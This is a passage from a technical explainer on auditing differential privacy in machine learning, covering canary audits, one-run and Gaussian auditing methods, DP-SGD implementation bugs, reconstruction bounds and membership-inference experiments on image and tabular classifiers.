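With no false positives among n withheld canaries, the upper bound on the FPR is about 3/n. The highest epsilon that an audit can certify is therefore about ln(n/3), and each extra unit of epsilon requires about 2.7 times as many withheld canaries. Certifying an epsilon of 8 takes roughly 9,000 withheld canaries, 10 takes about 66,000, and 20 takes about 1.5 billion. Certifying 200 would take about 2 × 10^87, which is infeasible.

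Because of this ceiling, an audit of a model with a large epsilon can report a much smaller number even when the attack is perfect. For example, a model might have a proved epsilon of 200, and an audit with 1,000 canaries of each kind might report 5.8. That is the maximum for an audit of this size, so the attack was perfect and the model may be leaking badly.

### Estimating mu instead

An auditor who knows the shape of the trade-off curve can get past this ceiling. For a Gaussian mechanism, a single number, mu, fixes the whole curve, and the attack's rates at one threshold are enough to estimate it:

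μ_lower = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR_upper) − Φ⁻¹(FNR_upper)

The auditor then converts the bound on mu into an epsilon at the chosen delta, using the formula from the previous section. In the example with 256 and 10 flagged canaries, the upper bounds are 1.69% for the FPR and 76.7% for the FNR. They give a mu of at least 1.39, or an epsilon of at least about 6.5, compared with 2.6 from the direct formula. An attacker would expect those counts from a mechanism with a mu of 1.67, whose epsilon is 8. With the perfect attack on 1,000 canaries of each kind, mu is at least 5.5 and epsilon at least 38, compared with 5.8 from the direct formula.

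The two methods differ so much because epsilon at a delta of 0.00001 depends on very rare outcomes. At an FPR of 1%, even the exact rates of this mechanism would give an epsilon of only 3.2. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) compares the approach to estimating the mean and variance of normally distributed data from a small sample and calculating how often extreme values occur, without having observed any.

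*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) converts an attack's error rates into mu, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, and then into epsilon. Applying this to DP-SGD reduced the number of training runs from thousands to two, because an auditor who sees every model update can get a measurement from each training step and combine them. When every step uses all the data, T steps with the same mu combine to a mu √T times as large. The estimates came close to the proved epsilon even on ordinary datasets, as long as the auditor could see all the updates. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) uses the same conversion for an attacker who sees only the finished model, where each observation requires training another model.

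A bound from mu is valid only if the real trade-off curve has the Gaussian shape even at FPRs far below those in the experiment. This assumption is reasonable for DP-SGD when the code works as intended, since its noise is Gaussian. But if a bug makes the program save a raw training record in one of every 5,000 runs, an auditor who trains 2,000 models will probably never see it, and the estimate of mu will be correct only for the runs without the bug. The direct formula would not detect the bug either, but its lower bound would still be valid because it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

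Estimating mu from two error rates also has a limit, though a much higher one. An epsilon of 200 corresponds to a mu of about 16, and certifying it this way would take around 10^16 canaries of each kind. To get past that limit, the auditor has to use the scores themselves instead of counting how many pass a threshold.

### Audits that need only one training run

The Clopper–Pearson calculation assumes independent trials, but canaries in the same model are not independent because each one affects what the model learns from the others. To make the example above strictly valid, the auditor would have to train a separate model for each of the 2,000 observations, which is far too expensive for a large model. Some researchers had instead tested many canaries in one model and treated the results as independent, without a proof that this was valid.

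Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) proved that a version of this shortcut is valid in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to insert it, trains once and sorts the canaries by score. The auditor then guesses "inserted" for the highest scores and "withheld" for the lowest, and skips the rest. If the algorithm satisfies differential privacy with a delta of zero, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the accuracy ceiling from the previous section, even if the auditor already knows the other answers. The auditor is therefore no more likely to reach a given number of correct guesses than to get at least that many heads by flipping a coin with that bias once per guess. The auditor reports the largest epsilon that the observed number of correct guesses rules out with 95% confidence. A small correction allows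 for a delta above zero.

For example, an epsilon of 4 allows an auditor to guess correctly at most 98.2% of the time. If the auditor reaches that accuracy over 10,000 guesses, the method certifies an epsilon of 3.87. The number of guesses again limits the epsilon that can be certified, so 2,000 correct guesses out of 2,000 certify only about 6.5.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained using DP-SGD with 5,000 canaries. For proved epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The auditor could see every training step and insert artificial gradients. At an epsilon of 8, the canaries lowered accuracy from 78% to 76%. The lower bounds may be slightly too high for a 95% confidence level, because the experimenters tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result.

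When the auditor could insert only images and see only the final model, the results depended heavily on the number of canaries. A small number gave too little data for a confident bound, but the model could not memorise all of them if there were too many. Adding ordinary training images alongside the canaries weakened the audit further.

Part of the gap comes from the method itself, so a better attack would not remove it. Steinke and colleagues simulated an ideal attack using 100,000 canary scores from a Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 4.38. The highest epsilon their method could certify was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. The method falls short because its proof has to hold for every algorithm with a given epsilon and delta, including contrived ones that use delta to produce a burst of correct guesses on rare occasions. Algorithms with normal noise do not behave like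 this.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identify exactly three reasons why a one-run audit can underestimate the true epsilon. They illustrate each with an algorithm that has no differential privacy (its epsilon is infinite) but that a one-run audit would barely distinguish from a private one.

- Only a few records may be exposed. An algorithm that picks one record at random and publishes it destroys that person's privacy, but tells the auditor nothing about the thousands of other canaries.
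- The harmful outcome may be rare. An algorithm that publishes the whole dataset 1% of the time and nothing otherwise will usually look harmless in a single run.
- The records may hide each other. If an algorithm publishes only whether the number of inserted records is odd or even, somebody who knows all the records but one can work out the last. The auditor chose the records by coin flips and must guess them all, and can do no better than chance.

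Skipping guesses helps when few records are exposed, because the auditor can concentrate on those. Records can also hide each other, which Keinan and colleagues call interference. This matters most for DP-SGD, since each step publishes a sum of many gradients. The standard remedy is to use Dirac canaries, each of which has an artificial gradient that is zero except in one coordinate, with a different coordinate for each canary.

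Keinan and colleagues found that putting several canaries on the same coordinate can help somewhat, since it gives the auditor more chances to find highly exposed ones. In a small experiment with 1,000 coordinates and a proved epsilon of 2, the average bound rose from 0.49 with one canary per coordinate to 0.62 with eight. They also proposed an adaptive audit, in which the auditor learns the correct answer after each guess and can use it in later guesses. In a one-step version of DP-SGD, the bounds from ordinary one-run audits fell once more than five canaries shared a coordinate, while those from the adaptive audit kept rising.

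A high result from a one-run audit is therefore strong evidence of leakage, but a low result is weak evidence of privacy. The audit measures what happens to typical canaries in a typical run, while the definition of differential privacy covers every record and every outcome. Keinan and colleagues warn against using such audits as a "fig leaf" for algorithms with poor guarantees.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

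The one-run method reduces each canary's score to a guess, which discards how high or low the score was. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri improved on it by using the trade-off curve instead of a single pair of epsilon and delta. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) explains that in their version, the auditor groups the canaries into sets, inserts one from each set and guesses which one it was.

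*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. At each training step, its auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in the direction of a canary, then sums these measurements over all T steps and divides by √T. If the canary was absent, the result contains only noise and follows a normal distribution centred on zero. If it was present, it also contributed a gradient of length C whenever the program sampled it, with probability q at each step. The result is then approximately normal, with mean √T · q · C and a slightly larger spread.

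In their experiments, T is 2,500, q is 0.0819, C is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.62. The mean is then about 4.1, so the two bell curves are about 1.56 standard deviations apart. This is close to the mu of 1.57 that Gomez and colleagues calculated for their classifier with a published epsilon of 8.

The auditor estimates the mean and standard deviation of both curves from thousands of canaries in one run. Sampling error leaves a range of plausible values for these four numbers, and the auditor reports the smallest epsilon that any values in that range imply. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proved epsilon of 8, this Gaussian method certified about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues and 3.3 for that of Steinke and colleagues. Across all settings, the Gaussian method certified between 63% and 84% of the proved epsilon. With only 100 canaries,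 it gave tighter bounds than the other two methods with nearly 2,500.

The auditor measures the distance between the curves directly, so the method avoids the limit that counting false positives puts on the epsilon an audit can measure. With 1,000 canaries, an auditor could in principle find that two curves lie 16 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 200.

This method depends on stronger assumptions than counting correct guesses does. The auditor must see the noisy gradient at every step, which an outsider normally cannot do. The scores must be normally distributed, each canary's gradient must have exactly the length C, and the gradients of the real training data must not affect the canaries' coordinates. Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores from real training runs with 500 simulations that contained no real data, and the two agreed closely except in the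 extreme tails, where they had few observations. For an idealised model of training, they also calculated that the error from treating the sum as normal is far smaller than the delta of 0.00001. But 5,000 canaries are too few to check directly whether outcomes with a probability of one in 100,000 follow the curve.

### Finding mistakes in the software

An audit result above the proved epsilon suggests a mistake, and one common mistake is scaling the noise to the wrong clipping limit. Suppose a program clips gradients to a length of 1 but scales the noise to a limit of 0.5. The noise is then half as large as the proof assumes. The model still trains normally, perhaps a little better than expected, so no ordinary test would reveal the problem. Agrawal and colleagues introduced this error and two others into a DP-SGD program with a claimed epsilon of 8, then audited each version with three methods.

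| Version of the program | True epsilon | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise scaled to half the clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps, with the noise unchanged | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Sampling rate twice the assumed rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit finds an error only if its result is above the claimed epsilon of 8. The method of Steinke and colleagues found none of the three errors, that of Mahloujifar and colleagues found two, and the Gaussian method found all three. Errors are harder to find when the claimed epsilon is large. An audit that counts false positives among 1,000 withheld canaries cannot certify an epsilon above 5.8, so it could not have found any of these errors. If the developer had claimed an epsilon of 20, no audit in the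 table would have contradicted the claim.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an audit of Backpropagation Clipping, a published training method whose code contained a similar mistake and did not provide the privacy its developers claimed. The developers had divided by the batch size when calculating how much noise to add, although the clipping step had already accounted for it, so the noise was too small by a factor of the batch size. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), a software library for such tests, simulates another frequent mistake, in which a programmer saves memory by clipping the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient. A model with a single parameter can reveal the resulting shortage of noise, so developers can run this test with little compute before training a large model.

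Auditors can also miss an error because they test a simplified version of the program. DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by a batch size. Dividing by a fixed number is post-processing, which does not increase the privacy loss. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that many programs instead divide by the number of examples in the batch, or by an expected number calculated from the size of the dataset. Both numbers change when one person joins the data, and so does the size of the noise after the division. An attacker can estimate the size of the noise from the many coordinates of the gradient, and the estimate is more accurate when there are more coordinates.

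The standard proof leaves out this step, and earlier audits examined the sum before the division. Wang and colleagues calculated that in some settings an attacker who misses half of the members could have an FPR below 20%, although the published analysis put it above 40%. They then audited single training steps in four published programs, three of which use Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD. All four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. The audits used small datasets because a sufficiently precise audit of a large one would have taken too much computation. They therefore do not show how much the error matters for a model trained on millions of records.

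### Measuring a model that already exists

All of these audits require control over training. An outside reviewer, or a company that wants to check a model it trained last year, has only the finished model and perhaps the data. Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), mainly at LinkedIn, proposed a metric called Epsilon* for this situation. The reviewer computes the model's loss on the training records and on similar records from outside the training data, then fits a normal distribution to a transformed version of each set of losses. The two fitted curves give the FPR and FNR of a simple loss attack at many thresholds. Epsilon* is the largest value, over all the thresholds, of ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) and three similar expressions, or zero if all of these are negative.

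The formula resembles the one for a canary audit, but its probabilities have a different meaning. In differential privacy, the records stay fixed, apart from the one the attacker is interested in, and the randomness comes from the noise in training. In Epsilon*, the model stays fixed and the randomness comes from drawing a record from the training data or from the wider population. Epsilon* therefore describes how well an attacker can tell members from non-members in one particular model. It is not a lower bound on the training algorithm's epsilon, because that epsilon covers all the models the algorithm might have produced. Reviewers can calculate Epsilon* even for a model trained without randomness, where the usual epsilon would have no useful value.

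Negoescu and colleagues calculated the metric for more than 500 models on two public datasets. It fell when they trained with differential privacy, and it was always below the epsilon used in training. The metric can therefore help developers compare versions of a model with little compute and decide which ones need more protection. It is a poor guide to the risk of the most exposed people, because it relies on the kind of loss attack that found no members at a low false positive rate in Carlini and colleagues' experiment.

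Any test of a finished model also depends on the comparison records. Erlingsson and colleagues give an extreme example in which every training image begins with a black pixel and every test image with a white one. An attacker could then separate members from non-members perfectly, even if the model had leaked nothing. Subtler differences occur in practice, for instance when a hospital compares patients from 2023, whose records trained the model, with patients from 2025. A canary audit avoids the problem by choosing at random, with coin flips, which canary records to include in the training set.

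*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits models that are already in use. It extends the one-run analysis to fixed sets of members and non-members and corrects the estimated leakage for differences between the two sets. The auditor doesn't need to change the data or the training program, but the result depends on how well the correction accounts for those differences.

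## Why do attacks often fail where the guarantee is weak?

Reconstruction attacks have failed against models with a proved epsilon in the hundreds and far beyond, and canary audits often certify less than half of the proved value. One possible explanation is that the proof has to hold against an attacker who knows every other record and has watched every training step, while most real attackers have neither advantage. Another is that many attacks try to recover a record's content, which takes more information than detecting its presence. The attacks may also be poor, which worries developers most because they cannot recall a published model when a better attack appears.

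### Attackers who do not know the other records

Lowy and colleagues calculated how much an attacker loses by not knowing the rest of the data. Their attacker knows a parent set X of 2n records, such as all the customers of a health insurer, and knows that the training set D is a random half of it. An algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-*practical membership privacy* (PMP) for that parent set if, for every record x in X and every set S of possible outputs,

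Pr[A(D) ∈ S | x ∈ D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. This resembles the definition of differential privacy, but the probabilities now also cover the random choice of the other records, and the guarantee concerns one parent set instead of every possible dataset. With a delta of zero, the attacker is right about any record at most 1/(1 + e^−ε) of the time, which is the usual accuracy ceiling applied to a less knowledgeable attacker.

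An algorithm with no differential privacy can satisfy PMP. In one of the paper's examples, the parent set is the numbers 0 to 5. The algorithm picks three of them at random, adds them up and publishes the remainder after division by 6, without noise. An attacker who knows two of the three numbers can work out the third, so the differential privacy epsilon is infinite. An attacker who knows only that three of the six were used learns much less, because the presence of any one number at most doubles or halves the probability of each possible result. The PMP epsilon is therefore ln(2), or 0.69, and this attacker is right at most two thirds of the time.

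AIM chooses its marginals with the exponential mechanism, a noisy selection method. According to the paper, this mechanism's PMP epsilon is 75 times smaller than its ordinary epsilon for certain parent sets. For those sets, a mechanism with an ordinary epsilon of 7.5 protects people as well as an epsilon of 0.1 would, and the attacker's maximum success rate drops from 99.9% to 52.5%.

Such a large reduction occurs only under narrow conditions. In the simulation that comes closest to this ratio, the parent set has only 12 records of five numbers each, and the mechanism uses six of them to pick a central point from 32 candidates. Lowy and colleagues multiplied two of the 12 records by 100, making them extreme outliers. With these outliers, an epsilon of 10 corresponded to a PMP epsilon of about 0.12. An attacker who knows the other five records can easily tell whether the sixth is an outlier,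 but one who is unsure about all of them cannot use the outliers nearly as well.

With normally distributed data and no added outliers, an epsilon of 28.5 became a PMP epsilon of 2.14, which still allows an attacker to be right 89% of the time. Most of the reduction came from the data being far from the worst case, which lowered the epsilon on this particular parent set to 5 even for an attacker who knows all the other records. The rest, from 5 to 2.14, came from the attacker not knowing all of those records.

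Lowy and colleagues also studied the Gaussian mechanism, used to release a noisy average of 100 records. An epsilon of 10 on the parent set corresponded to a PMP epsilon below 0.9, but at a delta of 0.01, the usual upper limit of 1/n for 100 records. Although these simulations show that an attacker's ignorance can matter a great deal, none involves a neural network, so they don't show how much that ignorance protects the training data of a model trained with DP-SGD.

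This kind of protection also lasts only while the attacker is unsure who is in the data. If the insurer later publishes a second model, or a customer list leaks, the attacker becomes less unsure, and PMP has no rule for adding up the privacy loss over several releases. Lowy and colleagues use PMP to interpret a large epsilon and do not recommend it as a replacement for differential privacy.

This distinction helps explain why different tests of the same model can disagree. A shadow-model test trains models on random halves of a dataset, so its attacker knows roughly what the PMP attacker knows. An audit that retrains the model with and without one canary keeps every other record fixed, as the definition of differential privacy does, so it can find more leakage.

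### Attackers who see only the finished model

The usual accounting for DP-SGD adds up the privacy loss of every step as if the attacker had seen the model after each one. Publishing only the final weights, which researchers call the hidden-state setting, reveals less.

Hiding the intermediate models can help because noise accumulates. Suppose the noise multiplier is 0.6 and a record takes part only in the first step, where it pushes one parameter by the clipping limit C. For an attacker who sees the model after that step, mu is 1.67 and epsilon is 8, as in the earlier example. Suppose 24 more steps follow, with gradients that don't depend on the result of the first. The final parameter then contains the noise of 25 steps, which has five times the standard deviation of one step's noise. For an attacker who sees only the final model, mu is 0.33 and epsilon is about 1.3.

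Theorists have proved that privacy improves in this way for convex problems, where the loss has no separate minima. Neural network losses are not convex, so a small change in an early step can send training down a different path, and later gradients may then preserve the record's influence that the noise would otherwise hide.

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) tests which of these effects is stronger. Its attacker sees only the initial and final models but knows the dataset, the batches and the training settings. Before training, the attacker chooses the gradients the target record contributes. Each has the maximum length C and lies entirely in one coordinate. After training, the attacker checks how far that coordinate has moved.

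When this gradient entered all 250 steps on CIFAR-10, the audit matched the proved epsilon, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra privacy. A large network has far more parameters than a batch has examples, so the real gradients add almost nothing to any single coordinate, and the target's contribution is easy to detect. On a network with only 68 parameters, the attacker first had to simulate the training to find a coordinate that the real data barely changed, but the audit was then nearly tight too.

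A real record enters only some of the batches, so Cebere and colleagues also inserted the gradient once every 5 or 25 steps, in longer runs with the same proved epsilon. In these runs, the audited epsilon was lower than the proved one, and the gap was larger when the insertions were rarer.

To test whether a stronger attacker could close this gap, they also let the attacker design the loss function, in a simplified model with a single parameter. The record contributed only to the first of 25 steps, and the attacker chose a loss that made this contribution bias every later gradient as strongly as possible. When the batch was large relative to the noise, the audit again matched the proof. With a small batch and a lot of noise, the measured privacy loss settled below the proved level but above zero. This suggests that hiding the steps does protect people in some training runs, though less than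 in convex problems. Developers still can't use this result to publish a smaller epsilon, because the failure of one attack doesn't rule out a stronger one.

### Recovering a record takes more information than detecting it

A membership attacker chooses between two possibilities, while an attacker reading a licence plate from a training photograph has to choose among thousands. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) derives a limit that depends on this difference. As with hidden attributes, the attacker's highest possible success rate with the model is the true positive rate that the guarantee allows when the false positive rate equals the chance of guessing correctly without the model. The table applies this rule to the Gaussian trade-off curve, which holds when every training step uses all the data. Delta is 0.00001, and all the possibilities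 are equally likely before the attacker sees the model.

| What the attacker must guess | Without the model | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 20 | Epsilon 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 candidates | 10% | 36% | 65% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| A four-digit code | 0.01% | 0.26% | 2% | 39% | 99% |
| A nine-digit number | 0.0000001% | under 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.5% | 58% |

An epsilon of 20 gives almost no protection against membership inference but still protects a nine-digit number fairly well. Even a low success rate can expose many people, however. If a bank trained a model on the four-digit codes of 100,000 customers with an epsilon of 8, the limit of 2% would allow an attacker to guess about 2,000 codes correctly, compared with 10 by blind guessing. Swanberg and colleagues prove limits for attacks on many people at once, provided that the attacker's uncertainty about each person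 is independent of their uncertainty about the others.

Hayes and colleagues built an attack to test how close an attacker can get to their limit. The attacker knows every other training image, sees the noisy gradient from every step and has a list of ten images, one of which is the target. It subtracts the known images' gradients from each noisy gradient, then picks the candidate whose gradient lines up best with what remains. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack came very close to the limit at epsilons of 1, 10 and 100, so the limit is nearly exact for a short list of candidates.

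Epsilon alone does not determine the limit on an attack's success rate. Hayes and colleagues fixed epsilon at 4 and trained for 100 steps with different sampling rates. With nearly all the data in every step, the limit for ten candidates was about 35%, and the attack reached 32%. With 1% of the data in each step, the limit was about 20%, and the attack reached 15%. The two runs have the same epsilon and delta but different trade-off curves.

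Without a shortlist, reconstruction was much harder. Another attack in the paper searched for an image whose gradients would explain the noisy ones. It started to work at epsilons between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. This attacker could see every gradient, whereas an earlier attack that used only the final model did far worse at large epsilons.

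Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, explain why these thresholds are so high and why they differ between datasets. They measure the privacy budget by rho (ρ), the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. For a Gaussian mechanism, rho is half the square of mu, and a rho of about 1.05 guarantees an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 0.00001.

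Rho limits how much information the model can reveal, on average, about one unknown record to an attacker who knows all the others. A rho of 1.05 allows about 1.5 bits. That is enough to reveal membership, which is a single bit, but too little to reliably reveal a random four-digit code, which contains about 13 bits, or a photograph, which contains thousands.

The threshold for reconstruction therefore depends on the entropy of the target, which measures how much the attacker does not already know about it. If a record consists of d values that vary independently, its entropy grows in proportion to d. For normally distributed values, the paper's lower bound on the attacker's squared error simplifies to

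relative error ≥ e^(−2ρ/d)

where 1 is the error of an attacker who always guesses the average. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For a record of that size, the error is at least 99.9% at a rho of 1.05 and 82% at a rho of 307, but only 14% at a rho of 3,072. This holds for any private algorithm and any attack.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues then built an attack to show that reconstruction becomes possible once rho is well above d. It targets linear regression in which the developer fits the model exactly and adds noise to the finished weights. At the exact solution, the gradients of all the records sum to zero, so an attacker who adds up the gradients of the known records gets a vector that points in the direction of the missing record. The noise distorts this direction, but the distortion shrinks as rho grows. In experiments on synthetic data and on ImageNet photographs of elephants and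 pandas, the reconstruction error fell sharply when rho was close to d.

These results fit the earlier experiments reasonably well. MNIST images have 784 values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. Setting rho to those numbers and converting at a delta of 0.00001 gives epsilons of about 970 and 3,450, which are within the ranges where the attack of Hayes and colleagues started to work. The comparison is rough, since the models and attacks differ and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

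When pixels depend on each other, the records may vary in only s directions. If the attacker knows which ones, the threshold falls from d to s. A collection of passport photographs with the same pose and background would probably be easier to reconstruct than a mixed collection of the same resolution. A row in a table may have only a few bits of entropy once the attacker knows the person's age, sex and postcode, and a weak guarantee then provides little protection.

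The proof that the attack succeeds covers only linear regression and assumes the attacker knows all the other records. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) describes a procedure for DP-SGD. The developer enters the noise multiplier and sampling rate of every run that used the training data, and estimates the entropy from samples of the same population. The procedure returns a lower bound on the reconstruction error. The developer can also set a target for this bound and calculate the noise required to meet it.

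Protection against reconstruction is enough only if membership is not sensitive. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own files. Employees may know that a file about a secret strategy exists, as long as they cannot get its contents from the assistant. Ganesh and colleagues therefore propose a guarantee that limits how much the model can improve someone's chance of guessing each secret, with stricter limits for more sensitive secrets. To apply it, the company must first identify every file that contains each secret, which Ganesh and colleagues consider perhaps the hardest part.

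### Whether the attacks are simply weak

If an attack reaches the proved epsilon, no proof can give a lower epsilon for that kind of attacker. Several audits of DP-SGD have come close to the proved epsilon, each giving the attacker different powers.

| Audit | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues (2021) | Every intermediate model | The dataset, the order of the batches and all the training settings | Reaches the proved epsilon |
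| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | Every intermediate model | The gradient of one record | Nearly reaches it |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) | Only the final model | One planted image | Close to it, though descriptions differ |
| Cebere and colleagues | Only the final model | The gradient of one record | Reaches it if the record enters every step, and otherwise falls short |

Modi and colleagues count the audit by Annamalai and De Cristofaro as nearly tight, meaning, for example, that its lower bound is within 30% of the proved epsilon. Cebere and colleagues list the same audit with earlier ones that left a significant gap. Both descriptions can be fair. If the proved epsilon is 10, a lower bound 30% below it is 7, which is fairly close in epsilon but makes the factor on the attacker's odds about 20 times smaller.

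These results confirm that better accounting alone can tighten the guarantee only slightly, and show that some earlier attacks were weak. On the same models where the chosen gradients gave a tight audit, Cebere and colleagues ran the standard attack, which scores a mislabelled canary by the model's loss. Its audit was loose in every setting and very loose in some. The canary's gradient does not always reach the clipping limit, and the loss only indirectly reflects the canary's effect on the weights.

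Outsiders cannot normally choose gradients, so a tight audit of this kind may exaggerate the everyday risk. But Cebere and colleagues cite work by Feng and Tramèr on privacy backdoors, in which an attacker designs a network and its starting weights so that a well-chosen record produces nearly the same one-coordinate gradients throughout training. A company could face such an attacker if it downloads a pre-trained model from an untrusted source and fine-tunes it on private data.

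Modi and colleagues tried to lower the measured epsilon, and their model passed the audits without a better proven guarantee. Their filtered DP-SGD gives each training example a score, usually the largest entry in its gradient. After each pass through the data, it permanently removes the highest-scoring examples in each class. On CIFAR-10, it removed five examples per class in each of 100 passes, or 10% of the training set in total.

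The filter does not change the proved epsilon. An example's score depends only on that example and the current model, which is already private. If two datasets differ in one record and the program removes the same number of top-scoring examples from each, the remaining datasets still differ in at most one record, so the usual proof applies to every later step.

Modi and colleagues audited the method with canaries from earlier research, training 200 models with each canary and 200 without it. The table gives the empirical epsilons for a small network with a proved epsilon of 10.

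| Canary | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, filtered | MNIST, unfiltered | MNIST, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to resemble another class | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image with a wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image built from the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

Across a wider set of tests with blank images and random records, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 cases. The exception was a classifier of shopping records, which lost more than four points. The measured epsilon rose slightly in three cases, which Modi and colleagues attribute to the small number of models.

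The researchers then tried to break their own method. They first optimised a canary image to escape the filter, but the filter still caught it within about 17 passes on average, and the image was easier to hide than the original. Attacks with artificial gradients worked better. In one, 500 canaries push a parameter in one direction and 600 slightly weaker ones push it back, so that they cancel out. The filter removes the stronger group, which exposes the weaker one. The measured epsilon rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. This does not contradict the proved epsilon of 10, because the audit measured the combined effect of hundreds of records. Attempts to produce the same effect with real inputs failed because the attacker could not control the size of their gradients throughout training.

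Modi and colleagues offer two explanations for the low values. The filtered algorithm may be more private than the proof implies, at least against an attacker who can plant only real inputs and see only the final model. Or current audits may miss some leakage, and researchers would need new tests to find it.

The first reading is hard to defend for every dataset. If hundreds of other examples in a class always had larger gradients than the target, the filter would use up its removals on them, and the target would stay in training with as much influence as before. A low result in these audits mostly reflects what happens to unusual records, because the filter finds and discards them early. Modi and colleagues checked whether removing the canaries exposed other people's records instead, and found none as exposed as the canary had been under ordinary DP-SGD. That makes the first reading more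 plausible for their three datasets, but the finding covers only the attacks they ran.

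## What do attacks find in classifiers and image models?

Several research groups have varied only the amount of noise in training, using the same data and attack. In most of these experiments, attack success fell sharply at epsilons far too large for the formal privacy guarantee to explain the drop. The drop was usually largest where the model had memorised the most, but some of the best-protected models had learned almost nothing.

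### The first measurements

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 10,000 records at epsilons from 0.01 to 1,000. Their attack scored each record by the model's loss on it. They set the threshold so that the attack labeled 5% of non-members as members, then counted the members it labeled correctly. The table gives the results on one of their datasets, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), with the tightest accounting method they tried. Accuracy loss is relative to the same model without privacy.

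| Epsilon | Network: accuracy lost | Network: members flagged | Logistic regression: accuracy lost | Logistic regression: members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0 | 51% | 122 |
| 10 | 53% | 108 | 9% | 329 |
| 100 | 32% | 205 | 0% | 456 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 269 | 0% | 530 |
| No privacy | 0% | 7,349 | 0% | 704 |

Without differential privacy, the network had memorised its training set, classifying every training image correctly but only 16.8% of new ones. Training with an epsilon of 1,000 cut the number of flagged members from 7,349 to 269. The logistic regression leaked less to begin with because its training and test accuracy differed by only seven points, and the noise removed a smaller share of that leakage.

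The low counts are weaker evidence of privacy than they seem. An attacker who accused 5% of people at random would flag about 500 of the 10,000 members, so almost every count with differential privacy is below chance. Carlini and colleagues later showed that attacks that use only the loss do badly when they are allowed few false accusations. With its ordinary threshold, the average training loss, the same attack had a TPR 40 percentage points above its FPR against the network at an epsilon of 1,000. The noise had stopped this attack from making confident accusations, but the model still revealed a good deal about membership. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that settings with little loss of accuracy gave little effective privacy, and warned that later attacks might infer more.

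Another attack from 2019, which also used the target model's weights, sometimes did as well against a model with an epsilon of 16 as against an unprotected one. On breast cancer records, diabetes records and face photographs, dropout, a routine technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, protected members better than training with an epsilon of 16. Training with an epsilon of 16 also reduced accuracy much more, from 84% to 46% on the faces. These datasets had between 569 and 1,140 records, and only a quarter of each was used for training, so each person had an unusually large influence on the model.

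### Very small amounts of noise

Newer attacks give a better test because they succeed at low false positive rates. Brännvall ran LiRA, RMIA and BaVarIA against classifiers trained with DP-SGD at noise multipliers of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (images) and Location and Purchase (tabular). The attacker had 64 shadow models trained with the same noise as the target, so the attack was adapted to the defence. The table shows the TPR of the best attack at an FPR of 1%, with test accuracy in brackets. Each result is an average over 32 target models.

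| Dataset | No noise | Sigma 0.01 | Sigma 0.1 | Sigma 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.6% (76.1%) | 4.9% (71.6%) | 3.8% (71.2%) | 1.3% (54.1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.3% (40.0%) | 2.8% (27.7%) | 2.4% (26.4%) | 1.2% (9.0%) |
| Location | 15.3% (66.4%) | 8.4% (64.6%) | 3.6% (55.8%) | 1.5% (7.1%) |
| Purchase | 2.1% (89.6%) | 1.7% (87.3%) | 1.6% (86.4%) | 1.2% (77.3%) |

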